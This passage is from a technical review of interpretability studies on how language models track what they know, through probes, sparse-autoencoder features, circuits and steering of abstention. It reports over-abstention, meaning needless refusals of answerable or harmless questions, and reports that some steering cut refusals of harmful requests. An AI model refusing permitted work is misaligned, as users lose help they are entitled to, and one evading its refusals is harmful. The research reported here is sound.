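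Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the direction with two alternatives. The first was a classifier trained on embeddings of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model, with no access to the activations. The second was the model's own confidence, stated as a percentage when asked. They fitted both the direction and the text classifier on TriviaQA. The ranges below cover the six models.

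| AUC on | Direction | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On new TriviaQA questions, the text classifier beat the direction for five of the six models, and a stronger version using decision trees beat it for all six. The wording of a trivia question evidently reveals much of what makes it hard for a model. The classifier did much worse on the other factual datasets, where the direction beat it in all but one case. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a signal about the model's own competence that the text lacks.

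That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison changes both the input and the method. The text classifier in the table is a logistic regression, while the direction is a difference in means, which may transfer better regardless of input. Computing a difference in means on the text summaries would have separated the effect of the method from that of the input.

The direction also has the threshold problem that Lavi and colleagues found with passages. For Ministral 8B, the direction from TriviaQA ranked the city questions well, with an AUC of 0.84, but its threshold classified only 50% of them correctly. A direction and threshold from the city questions classified 77% correctly.

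Not every dataset produced a direction that transferred. The directions from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, except those for cities and notable people. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that some of these directions reflect cues specific to one dataset, and that TriviaQA works best because it is so varied.

### The failure on mathematics

*No Answer Needed* reports that the trivia direction fails to generalise to mathematical reasoning, based on GSM8K, where its AUC was between 0.50 and 0.60. The direction did well on arithmetic questions such as 531 times 955, but it could rank these partly by separating large multiplications from small additions.

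The prompt probably contributed to this result. Its three worked examples go straight from the problem to a boxed number, so the models had to solve several steps without writing them down, and they were right only 10.7% to 44.3% of the time. The experiment therefore tested whether a trivia direction predicts success at mental calculation rather than mathematics more broadly.

When trained on GSM8K questions, the classifier had an accuracy between 65% and 67% on all six models, compared with about 50% for the trivia direction, so some signal was present in another direction. The trivia direction's performance also depended on the layer. On Llama 3.3 70B, its AUC on GSM8K was 0.50 at layer 76 and 0.63 at layer 32, though choosing a layer by its test result makes the second figure somewhat optimistic.

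### Replies of "I don't know"

Some of the models replied "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt required an answer in a fixed format. These questions scored lower on the trivia direction than questions the models answered wrongly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret the direction as a measure of confidence, with the model abstaining when confidence is very low.

A famous name seems to raise an answer's score whether or not the answer is right. On questions about birth years, Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, but one of its highest-scoring wrong answers was for A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882, not 1892 as the model answered. Its correct answer for the actor Jim Carter scored low. The direction may overlap with the features for familiar names that other researchers have found with sparse autoencoders.

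The link between the direction and abstention is weaker than it looks, because the training labels counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Any abstentions in the training data therefore helped define the low end of the direction. Removing them before computing the direction would show whether abstentions still fall there. Kazei also found, using obscure facts, that a low chance of being right is not enough to make a model decline to answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not steer activations along the direction, so their results do not show that it affects abstention.

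### Internal Confidence

A probe needs graded answers from the model it reads. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, avoid this with a method called Internal Confidence, which requires no training:

1. Ask the model to reply only "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer the question accurately, and run it once without letting it write a reply.
2. Take the activation h at each layer and at each of the last few tokens. Apply the matrix that the model normally uses after its last layer to turn activations into word scores, and keep the scores s for the two replies. Then P(yes | h) = e^(s_yes) / (e^(s_yes) + e^(s_no)).
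3. Average these probabilities across the layers and then across the tokens, with weights proportional to e^(−αd²), where d is the distance from the last layer or the last token.

Chen and colleagues set α to 1, which gives the last layer about 72% of the weight, the one before it 27%, and all the others together little more than 1%. The same weights apply to the tokens, so the activation at the last layer and last token, which determines the model's reply, contributes about half of the result. Computing Internal Confidence is therefore close to asking the model a yes-or-no question and reading the probability of "Yes", with some smoothing from neighbouring activations.

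The smoothing raised AUC for two of the three models. Averaged over TriviaQA, a science question set and GSM8K, AUC rose from 0.555 to 0.642 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 0.609 to 0.671 on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. On the smaller Phi-3-mini, it stayed at 0.598.

These scores are modest, but the predictions take little time to compute. On GSM8K with the Qwen model, Internal Confidence took 0.3 seconds per question. Methods that generate an answer and then judge it took between 10 and 181 seconds, and the best of them had an AUC of 0.685, compared with 0.668 for Internal Confidence. On TriviaQA, seven of the eight answer-based methods did better than Internal Confidence, by up to six points.

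Chen and colleagues did not include a trained probe in their comparison. On TriviaQA, Internal Confidence had an AUC of 0.687 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the correctness direction had an AUC of 0.804 with Llama 3.1 8B. The gap probably reflects some benefit from training, but the size of that benefit is uncertain because the two studies used different prompts and grading rules.

### Asking the model how sure it is

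Researchers can also ask the model whether it knows the answer and accept its reply. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked for a percentage. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses a yes-or-no question, with a prompt that tells the model to answer "Yes" only if it knows the answer and is sure of it.

The percentages the models gave were poor predictors on factual questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, they had an AUC of 0.50 on all four factual datasets. Small models may give nearly the same percentage every time, which makes it useless for ranking questions. The probability of "Yes" avoids this problem because it varies continuously, so asking the model can predict better than these percentages do.

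Llama 3.3 70B gave more informative percentages. The direction was still better on all four factual datasets, for example by 0.88 to 0.69 on cities, but asking the model for its confidence was better on arithmetic (0.91 to 0.84) and GSM8K (0.60 to 0.50). According to the preprint's text, the direction beats the best baseline on arithmetic by 28 to 39 points, but the preprint's table contradicts this for Llama 3.3 70B. The study included only one large model, so it is hard to tell whether asking improves with size. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well report their confidence better.

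Asking the model whether it knows the answer requires neither labels nor access to activations. The model's confidence can also be checked with little compute. *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception* (2025) proposes changing the question's format and treating a loss of confidence as a sign that the model was initially overconfident.

### Reasoning models

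Current models often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so the activations at the end of the question come long before the result. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested how well a linear probe on these activations predicts success on mathematics and programming problems. They trained their probes on such problems instead of transferring a direction from trivia, and the probes predicted success fairly well for ordinary models. On mathematics, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an AUC of about 0.8, compared with about 0.7 for a classifier that uses only word frequencies.

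GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, lets the user set how much it reasons. Lugoloobi and colleagues sampled five solutions to each problem and counted the model as successful if the most common answer was right:

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Probe AUC | Word-frequency AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

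More reasoning made the model more accurate but its success harder to predict. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the signal remains but is no longer linear, because a small neural network trained on the same activations reached 0.76 at high effort. But on a set of competition problems, where the task was to predict the share of correct samples, such a network did much worse than the linear probe at high effort. A simpler possibility is that success now depends partly on what happens during the reasoning, which begins after the activations at the end of the question are recorded.

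Reading activations later should help in that case, but one token may not be enough. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that linear probes on single tokens in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS were near chance at predicting the final answer, while probes that combined many tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones, succeeded. A correctness probe may behave differently, because these probes predicted which answer the model would give, not whether it would be right.

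### Knowledge, difficulty or confidence

A probe that predicts correct answers could be detecting at least three things: that the model has the fact, that the question is easy for this model and most others, or that the model is about to answer with confidence, rightly or wrongly. These usually occur together, so a high AUC on an ordinary question set is only weak evidence of which one the probe detects.

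Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) reflects only how difficult a question is. They trained two models of the same design on different data and compared their P(IK) on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. On the 650 questions that only model A got right, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On the 826 that only B got right, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. P(IK) therefore depends partly on what the particular model knows, but the differences are small, and most of its success on the full test set probably comes from questions being easy or hard for both models.

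Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition problems with difficulty ratings based on the results of secondary-school students. Their probes recovered these ratings from the models' activations with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but recovered the models' own success rates with only 0.40 to 0.64. Noise may explain part of the gap, since they estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from five samples per problem, but the gap remained with the Qwen models, for which they drew 50. Still, the probe for GPT-OSS-20B's success predicted its failures better than the human ratings did at every level of effort.

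Four kinds of data would separate the three readings, because they predict different scores:

| Case | Difficulty | Confidence | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one of two models answers the question correctly | Same for both | Higher for the more consistent model | Higher for the correct model |
| The model gives the same wrong answer every time | Depends on the question | High | Low |
| Researchers teach the model the right answer | Unchanged | Rises | Rises |
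| Researchers teach the model a false answer | Unchanged | Rises | Stays low |

The fine-tuning experiment with KEEN belongs in the third row. The scores rose although the names stayed the same, so difficulty alone cannot explain the change. But the paragraphs used for fine-tuning were true, so the model presumably became both better informed and more confident. The experiment also covered whole subjects instead of single facts.

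Mistakes that a model makes consistently are a harder test for a probe. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports a related result for reasoning. A probe for whether an argument is valid was accurate on ordinary cases but fell to chance or below on arguments that fooled the model. Tests built around confident factual errors could show whether those errors also look like knowledge inside a model.

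To test whether a probe measures confidence or knowledge, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on the true birth years of a hundred obscure people and another on invented years, until both copies answered with equal consistency. A probe that scored the two copies alike would be measuring confidence.

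## Features and circuits for known and unknown entities

Training a probe requires labels, which may track something other than the model's knowledge. Another approach is to split activations into many features without using labels, then look for features that respond to names the model knows or to names it doesn't. Researchers can then study what activates these features and what changes when they turn them up or down.

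### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation h as a sum of a few vectors from a long learned list. Each vector d_j on the list belongs to one feature, and the number a_j is how active that feature is:

a = JumpReLU(W h + c)

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

The first line is the encoder. It computes a score for each feature, and the JumpReLU function sets the score to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the decoder vectors d_j. Training adjusts both to minimise this sum:

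(squared distance between h and its reconstruction) + λ × (number of active features)

The list has many more features than h has coordinates, but the penalty λ keeps most features at zero on any one token. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature and then name it, so a label such as "unknown name" is their interpretation.

If a feature's activity rises by α and the others stay the same, the sum changes by exactly αd_j. Raising a feature's activity is therefore the same as steering along its decoder vector, h′ = h + αd_j. Suppose the decoder vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activities are 2, 0 and 5, and b is zero. The sum is then (5, 4). Raising the third activity from 5 to 8 gives (6.8, 6.4), which is the old sum plus 3 × (0.6, 0.8). In practice, researchers add the vector to the original activation, not the reconstruction, which preserves the part of the activation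 that the autoencoder failed to capture.

### Finding features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method to study the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, and repeated much of the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They took 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and tested the Gemma models on attributes such as a film's director or a city's country. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that a model can guess an attribute of an entity it doesn't know, or know an entity but fail on the chosen attributes.

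They then recorded each SAE feature's activation at the last token of the name. A feature's score for unknown entities is the share of unknown names that activate it minus the share of known names that do, so a feature active on 70% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.65. The score for known entities is the reverse. They scored each feature separately on the four entity types and kept the one whose lowest score was highest, so that a feature that works only for films would not be selected. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text.

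Scores in Gemma 2 2B rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. In all three models, the features that worked for all four types were in the middle layers. "Michael Jordan" activates the chosen known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activates the unknown-entity feature. The same happens with *12 Angry Men* and the invented *20 Angry Men*.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity feature was active on 53% to 76% of them, depending on the model, and the known-entity feature on 6% to 22%. The features carry over to names outside the original dataset, but the unknown-entity feature was inactive on almost half of the new songs in both Gemma models, so its inactivity is poor evidence that an entity is known. Some of the titles may still have appeared in the training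 data.

A simpler explanation is that the features respond to how predictable a token is. The last word of a famous title, for example, is easy to guess from the words before it. Across a large sample of web text, the correlation between the features and token probability was at most 0.07. This test is fairly weak, since a feature that is zero on 97% or more of tokens can hardly correlate strongly with a quantity that varies on all of them. Comparing known and unknown names with equally predictable tokens would be a stronger test.

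### Steering refusals and invented answers

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in base models, which have learned only to continue text, using SAEs trained on those models. They then tested the features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which further training had taught to decline some questions. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities of each type and counted the replies that contained common refusal phrases.

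The chat model declined some of these questions without any intervention. Adding the unknown-entity vector at the last token of the name and at the formatting tokens after the question raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for all four types. Adding the known-entity vector lowered it only slightly. Refusals fell sharply when Ferrando and colleagues edited every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it could no longer write along the unknown-entity direction. This edit has much the same effect as directional ablation at every layer.

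For comparison, Ferrando and colleagues steered with ten random SAE features at the same layer and strength. This control is important because the added vectors were about twice as long as the activation itself. They chose strengths between 400 and 550, where results can be irregular. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. At a strength of 400, it replied that it could find no information about him, but at 500 it called him a professional soccer player, although the players in the dataset are basketball players.

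The evidence that steering can cause refusals is much stronger than the evidence that it can cause confabulation. Gemma 2 2B declined to answer a question about an invented player, Wilson Brown, but made up an answer when Ferrando and colleagues turned up the known-entity feature. Across the full set of questions, however, turning up the feature had only a small effect, and in Llama 3.1 8B it did not reduce refusals at all. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B than in the 2B model.

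Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training reuses a mechanism the base model already had. Editing the weights to remove the base model's direction is better evidence for this than steering with an oversized vector. If chat training had created a separate detector for unfamiliar names, the edit should have made little difference to refusals.

The same features had a small effect when the model was asked whether it knew an entity. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown entities. Turning up the known-entity feature made "Yes" somewhat more likely, and turning up the unknown-entity feature on known names made it less likely.

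### The effect on attention

A feature at the last token of a name influences later tokens through attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a transformer. To find the relevant heads, Ferrando and colleagues copied activations from a run with a known entity into a run with an unknown one and measured how far the prediction moved towards the known entity's answer. Early heads combine the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads move attributes from that token to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head in layer 20 promotes words such as "NBA" and "Clippers".

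These later heads attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Turning up the unknown-entity feature lowered their attention even when the name was known, and turning up the known-entity feature raised it. Ferrando and colleagues compared the average change across all later heads with the change from each of ten random features:

| Model | Known-entity feature raised attention significantly more | Unknown-entity feature lowered attention significantly more |
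|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the second-best unknown-entity feature passed 9 of the 10 comparisons. Overall, the unknown-entity feature seems to make declining more likely and facts harder to retrieve. A steered model may therefore decline a question about a famous player partly because less information about him reaches the end of the prompt.

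### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a more complete circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced the model's neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, using a relative of the SAE that reproduces what the neurons compute instead of reconstructing an activation. They could then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt, which shows how features activate or inhibit one another on the way to the reply.

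They used a name the model doesn't know, Michael Batkin. When the prompt was plain text to be continued, "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model wrote that he plays pickleball. When a user asked the assistant which sport he plays, it apologised and said that it could find no record of him. The attribution graphs suggest that the assistant's reply depends on three steps:

1. Features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. Declining is therefore the default.
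2. "Unknown name" features add to this. The parts of the name and a general feature for first names activate them, so they too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.
3. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates features specific to that person, which activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit both the "unknown name" and the "can't answer" features.

The word "sport" promotes the names of sports, whoever the question is about. The "can't answer" features outweigh this effect for Batkin but not for Jordan.

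Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by changing features in the original model:

| Question | Normal reply | Change to the features | Reply after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | "Known answer" and "known entity" turned up | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | "Known answer" inhibited | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
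| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | "Unknown name" turned up | Does not decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | "Known answer" turned up | Confabulates |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he did not write | "Known answer" and "known entity" strongly inhibited | Declines |

Most of these results fit the circuit, but turning up the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, the unknown-entity feature produced a refusal about a well-known basketball player. The two models may differ, or the features specific to Jordan may have been strong enough to keep the "can't answer" features off.

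### A familiar name and a missing fact

A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact the question asks for. Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, and Claude 3.5 Haiku credited him with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that other people wrote. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, although less so than for Jordan. This probably happened because the name was familiar enough to suppress the default of declining, and the model then produced the most plausible title. Batson's name was less familiar, so the model declined, although he has written papers and is an author of the study.

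Even the "known answer" features may therefore respond more to who the question is about than to what the user wants to know about them. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the circuit reflects the model's deeper awareness of its own knowledge or just a plausible guess based on the name.

The features in Gemma have the same limitation. A player counts as known if the model gets two attributes right, even if it gets every other attribute wrong. The activation at the last token of the name also cannot reflect any part of the question that comes after the name. A model that relied only on name recognition would make the kind of mistake that Mistral 7B made about A. A. Milne's birth year.

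Ferrando and colleagues did find a later signal, at a formatting token after the whole question. They searched for features there in the chat version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B, using only questions that the model answered. The best feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. This feature could reflect whether the specific fact is available to the model, but it could also reflect whether the model recognizes the name, since wrong answers are more common for obscure entities. To test this, researchers could ask many questions about the same famous person and check whether the feature's activation differs between those the model can answer and those it can't.

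### Limits of the circuit evidence

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases, which they call existence proofs, come from these successes. The graphs show that a default-refusal circuit operates on a handful of prompts in one model, but not how many of the model's confabulations it explains.

The graphs also describe the replacement model, which reproduces the original imperfectly. Because the method copies the original model's attention patterns and treats them as fixed, a graph can't show that recognizing a name changes how much later heads attend to it, which is one of the main effects found in Gemma.

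The interventions avoid some of these problems because they change the original model, and its replies don't depend on how anyone interprets a graph. But the interventions worked only at strengths well above the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Declining is also probably not the default in every chat model. Kazei's Qwen3-1.7B never declined obscure questions about facts from before its cutoff. If declining had been its default, it should have declined at least some questions about unfamiliar subjects. The default in Claude 3.5 Haiku probably comes from how Anthropic trained it to behave as an assistant, since the same model guessed freely when it was only continuing text. The more general claim that the familiarity of a name affects abstention has better support in newer models. Itai and colleagues changed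 how often Qwen3-4B abstains with a difference-in-means direction computed from real and invented names.

### Neurons for ambiguous questions

A model may also need to abstain because a question is ambiguous, such as "Who was the president in 1989?", which doesn't name a country. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) compared such questions with versions that supply the missing detail. By "neuron" they mean a single coordinate of the layer 14 activation, which they averaged over all tokens of the question.

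A logistic regression on all the coordinates was right 91% to 97% of the time. Adding noise to just one of the coordinates with the largest weights in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, or three in Llama 3.1 8B, sharply reduced its accuracy. The same coordinates stood out on both datasets, AmbigQA and SituatedQA, and a classifier that used only these coordinates was nearly as accurate as the full one.

For steering, they used ambiguous questions that each model had answered directly, so abstention started at 0%. They pushed either the selected coordinates or the whole activation along a direction for abstention:

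| Model | Coordinates selected | Abstention, selected coordinates (AmbigQA / SituatedQA) | Abstention, whole activation (AmbigQA / SituatedQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 52.0% / 50.4% | 62.8% / 93.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 18.0% / 23.8% | 68.8% / 73.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 13.2% / 11.6% | 53.6% / 56.8% |

Steering in the opposite direction turned between 17% and 56% of abstentions into direct answers. In Llama, three coordinates account for more than half of the full effect, but in the other two models a single coordinate accounts for only a fifth to a third.

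Question length could explain much of this. The clear questions are usually longer, because someone has added a date, place or other detail. Language models often have a few coordinates with very large values at the first token and small values elsewhere. If such a coordinate has the value 500 at the first token and about zero afterwards, its average is 50 over ten tokens but 36 over fourteen. A probe could then separate clear questions from ambiguous ones by length, without detecting ambiguity.

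Two other results fit this explanation. The probes reached their full accuracy before layer 5, which is early for something as abstract as ambiguity. The classifiers built on the selected coordinates also labelled 89% to 99% of 1,000 trivia questions as clear, and trivia questions tend to be long. The steering results show that these coordinates affect behaviour, but not that they represent ambiguity, since greatly changing an influential coordinate can alter a reply for many reasons. Repeating the experiment with pairs of equal length would resolve most of this uncertainty.

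### Neurons associated with hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, studied individual neurons, the units inside the layers that process each token separately. They measured each neuron's contribution while the model wrote its answer as the length of the vector the neuron adds, divided by the length of its layer's whole output. They then trained a logistic regression on these contributions to separate correct from incorrect answers to trivia questions, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The neurons with positive weights, fewer than one in a thousand, are the H-Neurons.

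On new trivia questions, the classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time across six models, including Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. On questions about invented entities, the classifiers were right 72% to 97% of the time for five of the six models, but only 43% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, below the 51% from random neurons. Because the method reads neurons while the model is answering, it could detect signs of a wrong answer without finding anything that controls the earlier choice between answering and declining.

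Turning up the H-Neurons generally made the models more compliant. They more often accepted false premises, followed misleading passages, gave in to users who wrongly corrected them and complied with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent a general tendency to go along with the user. This extends the finding from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features specific to the question, such as those for sports, pushed the model to answer. Gao and colleagues also report that the neurons still predict errors in the base models, which agrees with the finding in Gemma that part of the mechanism exists before chat training.

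*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, MedGemma 4B. Detection still worked. For Gemma, the AUC was 0.81 on trivia and 0.97 on biomedical questions, but only 0.63 on questions people had typed into a search engine.

The selected neurons were much less distinctive than the original study suggests. Of the 22 that Cavus and colleagues checked in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. A penalty that favours using few neurons tends to pick one from each correlated group more or less arbitrarily, so slightly different data can produce a different set. No neuron was selected for all three kinds of question. A small set of neurons can therefore predict errors well even if those neurons aren't where the model represents errors.

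The causal effects were also small. Setting the selected neurons to zero in Gemma lowered trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large, although Cavus and colleagues report that random neurons do not reproduce the effect. The drop is also hard to interpret because they counted every refusal as an incorrect answer. Accuracy would fall whether zeroing the selected neurons made the model answer wrongly more often or, as the compliance account predicts, decline more often.

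## What happens to answer rates when the direction is added or removed

Accuracy alone could not show whether switching off neurons made a model give more wrong answers or decline to answer more often. Studies that steer a model along an abstention direction directly measure how often it declines, using the abstention and over-abstention rates.

Both rates should rise because steering raises every question's score by the same amount. The order of the questions stays the same, and only the share on the abstaining side changes. Steering is therefore much like moving a classifier's threshold. It can make a model abstain more often without reliably improving its choice of which questions to abstain on.

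### Steering with the direction for missing text

Lavi and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT with the directions they had derived from four reading-comprehension datasets. They added the unit vector at a single layer and token, just before the reply, at strengths from −2 to 2. GPT-4o mini judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels on all 50 replies that the researchers checked. At the two extremes, the average abstention rates were:

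| Strength | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| −2 | 19.4% | 2.0% |

Separate rates for the two models appear only as curves in a chart. Abstention rose sharply with strength for both models on every dataset.

The paper's summary gives a 96% abstention rate after the direction is added. This matches the average of the two rates in the first row, so it includes needless refusals as well as justified ones.

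At −2, the models attempted about 81% of the questions whose answers were not in the passage. Nobody graded these attempts, and some may have been correct answers from memory.

Lavi and colleagues describe this second result as ablation, but they subtracted a fixed amount. Ablation would have erased the differences in score between questions, whereas subtraction lowers all the scores equally, so the unanswerable questions still score higher. That may be why the models still declined 19.4% of them but only 2.0% of the others. The experiment shows that the direction can change how often a model declines, but not that the model needs the direction to tell the two kinds of question apart.

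The controls also have two gaps. Lavi and colleagues measured the effect on the same validation examples they had used to select the direction, and they did not test random directions of the same length. Reusing the examples is probably a minor problem, because if the direction did nothing, picking the best of many candidates would be unlikely to change abstention by 77 points on unanswerable questions and 93 on answerable ones. A random direction also seems unlikely to make a model give one particular reply nearly every time.

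That particular reply is the bigger problem, because the prompt asked for the word "unanswerable" and the researchers selected the direction for making its first piece, "un", more likely. At least three things could then produce the result:

- The model treats the passage as if it lacked the answer.
- The model becomes more willing to use whatever fallback the prompt offers, regardless of the passage.
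- The model becomes more likely to write "un", for any reason.

The last explanation can't fully account for the direction, because the direction also separates answerable from unanswerable questions without steering. But a single vector can combine several of these effects. One useful test would keep the direction and change the prompt, for instance by asking the model to write "skip" when the passage lacks the answer. If adding the direction then produced "skip", it would be doing more than promoting one word. If it also worked with no fallback in the prompt, it would involve the model's own way of declining. Without such tests, the 96% applies only to models that have already been given a one-word way to decline.

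### Dose and layer for three causes of abstention

Itai and colleagues let the model decline in its own words, and they included the random control. For each of the three causes of abstention, they derived a direction from 64 minimal pairs and tested it on 128 others. They steered Qwen3-4B at each of its 36 layers in turn, adding and subtracting the direction at strengths of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. They did this with the model's thinking mode, in which it reasons before it answers, both on and off. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the replies.

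At a strength of 16, each direction had these effects on its own kind of question:

| Cause | Effect of adding the direction | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | More abstention on ambiguous questions and on clear ones | Less abstention on ambiguous questions |
| Missing knowledge | More abstention on questions about invented entities and on those about real ones | Less abstention on questions about invented entities |
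| Human values | More refusals of harmless requests | Fewer refusals of harmful requests |

The model already refused every harmful request without steering, so adding the human-values direction could only worsen its results on this test. For the other two causes, over-abstention rose along with abstention, as expected from adding a constant vector. Itai and colleagues report that additions cause excessive abstention at moderate strengths and above. Over-abstention was low to begin with, so subtraction could reduce it only slightly.

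These effects were concentrated in the middle layers. The largest were at layer 20 for ambiguous queries, layer 19 for missing knowledge and layer 17 for human values. Steering the early layers often reduced the output to repetition, so the researchers excluded those layers from their analysis.

The exact layer numbers are not very reliable. A rate near 50% on 128 questions has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 128), or about 4.4 percentage points. The three runs for each condition used the same questions, so the spread between runs doesn't include this error. Itai and colleagues also picked the most effective layers from the test results, which makes the effects at those layers look somewhat larger than they would on new questions. The finding that the middle of the network works best is much more reliable, because the pattern holds across many layers and all three causes.

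The groups of questions also separate most in the middle layers for two of the causes, missing knowledge and human values. Itai and colleagues measured this with the Fisher discriminant ratio, which compares the distance between two groups' averages with the spread inside the groups. The ratio peaked at 1.15 in layer 23 for missing knowledge and at 2.65 in layer 21 for human values, a few layers after steering worked best. For ambiguous queries, it did not rise noticeably in the middle layers, yet steering still worked. A direction can apparently change a model's behaviour even where it separates the questions poorly, so probe accuracy is an unreliable guide to where steering will succeed.

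Raising the strength increased the effect until, at 32, the output broke down in some conditions. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Itai and colleagues used strengths between 0.25 and 8, because the distance between its group averages is roughly a tenth of the distance in Qwen3-4B. Dividing the strength by this distance would make strengths more comparable between the models. In some layers of Qwen3-4B the distance reaches about 100, so a strength of 16 there is about a sixth of the distance.

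Random directions produced no clear systematic change in either rate. This rules out the explanation that any push of that size makes Qwen3-4B decline, although the control used only one run per condition. Directions computed from loosely matched sets of questions worked, but less well than those from minimal pairs.

Thinking mode made little difference. At a strength of 16, the correlation between the two modes across layers was 0.94 for abstention and 0.93 for over-abstention. Steering changed the model's reasoning as well as its reply. Asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, the unsteered model credited a 1940 bill to Senator Robert Dole, who was a teenager at the time. With the direction for ambiguous queries added at layer 19, the model reasoned that there were several pieces of legislation and asked which bill the user meant.

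Subtracting a direction could make the model answer a question it had correctly declined. When asked about the last no-hitter by the Eco Tough-Guys, an invented baseball team, the model at first replied that this was not a recognised team. After the direction for missing knowledge was subtracted, the model placed the team in a real league in its reasoning and gave a date in June 2023. A direction for one cause of abstention could also affect abstention that had a different cause.

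The main limit is that the judge only decided whether each reply was an abstention. If steering made the model name the wrong author of *Pride and Prejudice*, both rates would stay the same. The rates also don't show whether the model would have correctly answered the answerable questions it newly declined. If it would have got most of them wrong, the extra over-abstention would be welcome. Itai and colleagues checked output quality only in individual examples, so their results show that steering can control abstention, but not that it makes the model more reliable.

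### Training the effect into the weights

Steering that depends on the question could avoid some of this damage. One way is to steer only when a probe detects a question the model can't answer. Another is to train the model so that its own weights produce the same change in activations.

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, take the second approach. CASAL stands for Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning, where "amortized" means that training pays once for something the model would otherwise need for every question. The method has three steps:

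1. Sample ten answers to each training question. A question with at least seven correct answers counts as known and one with at least seven wrong answers counts as unknown. The rest are left out.
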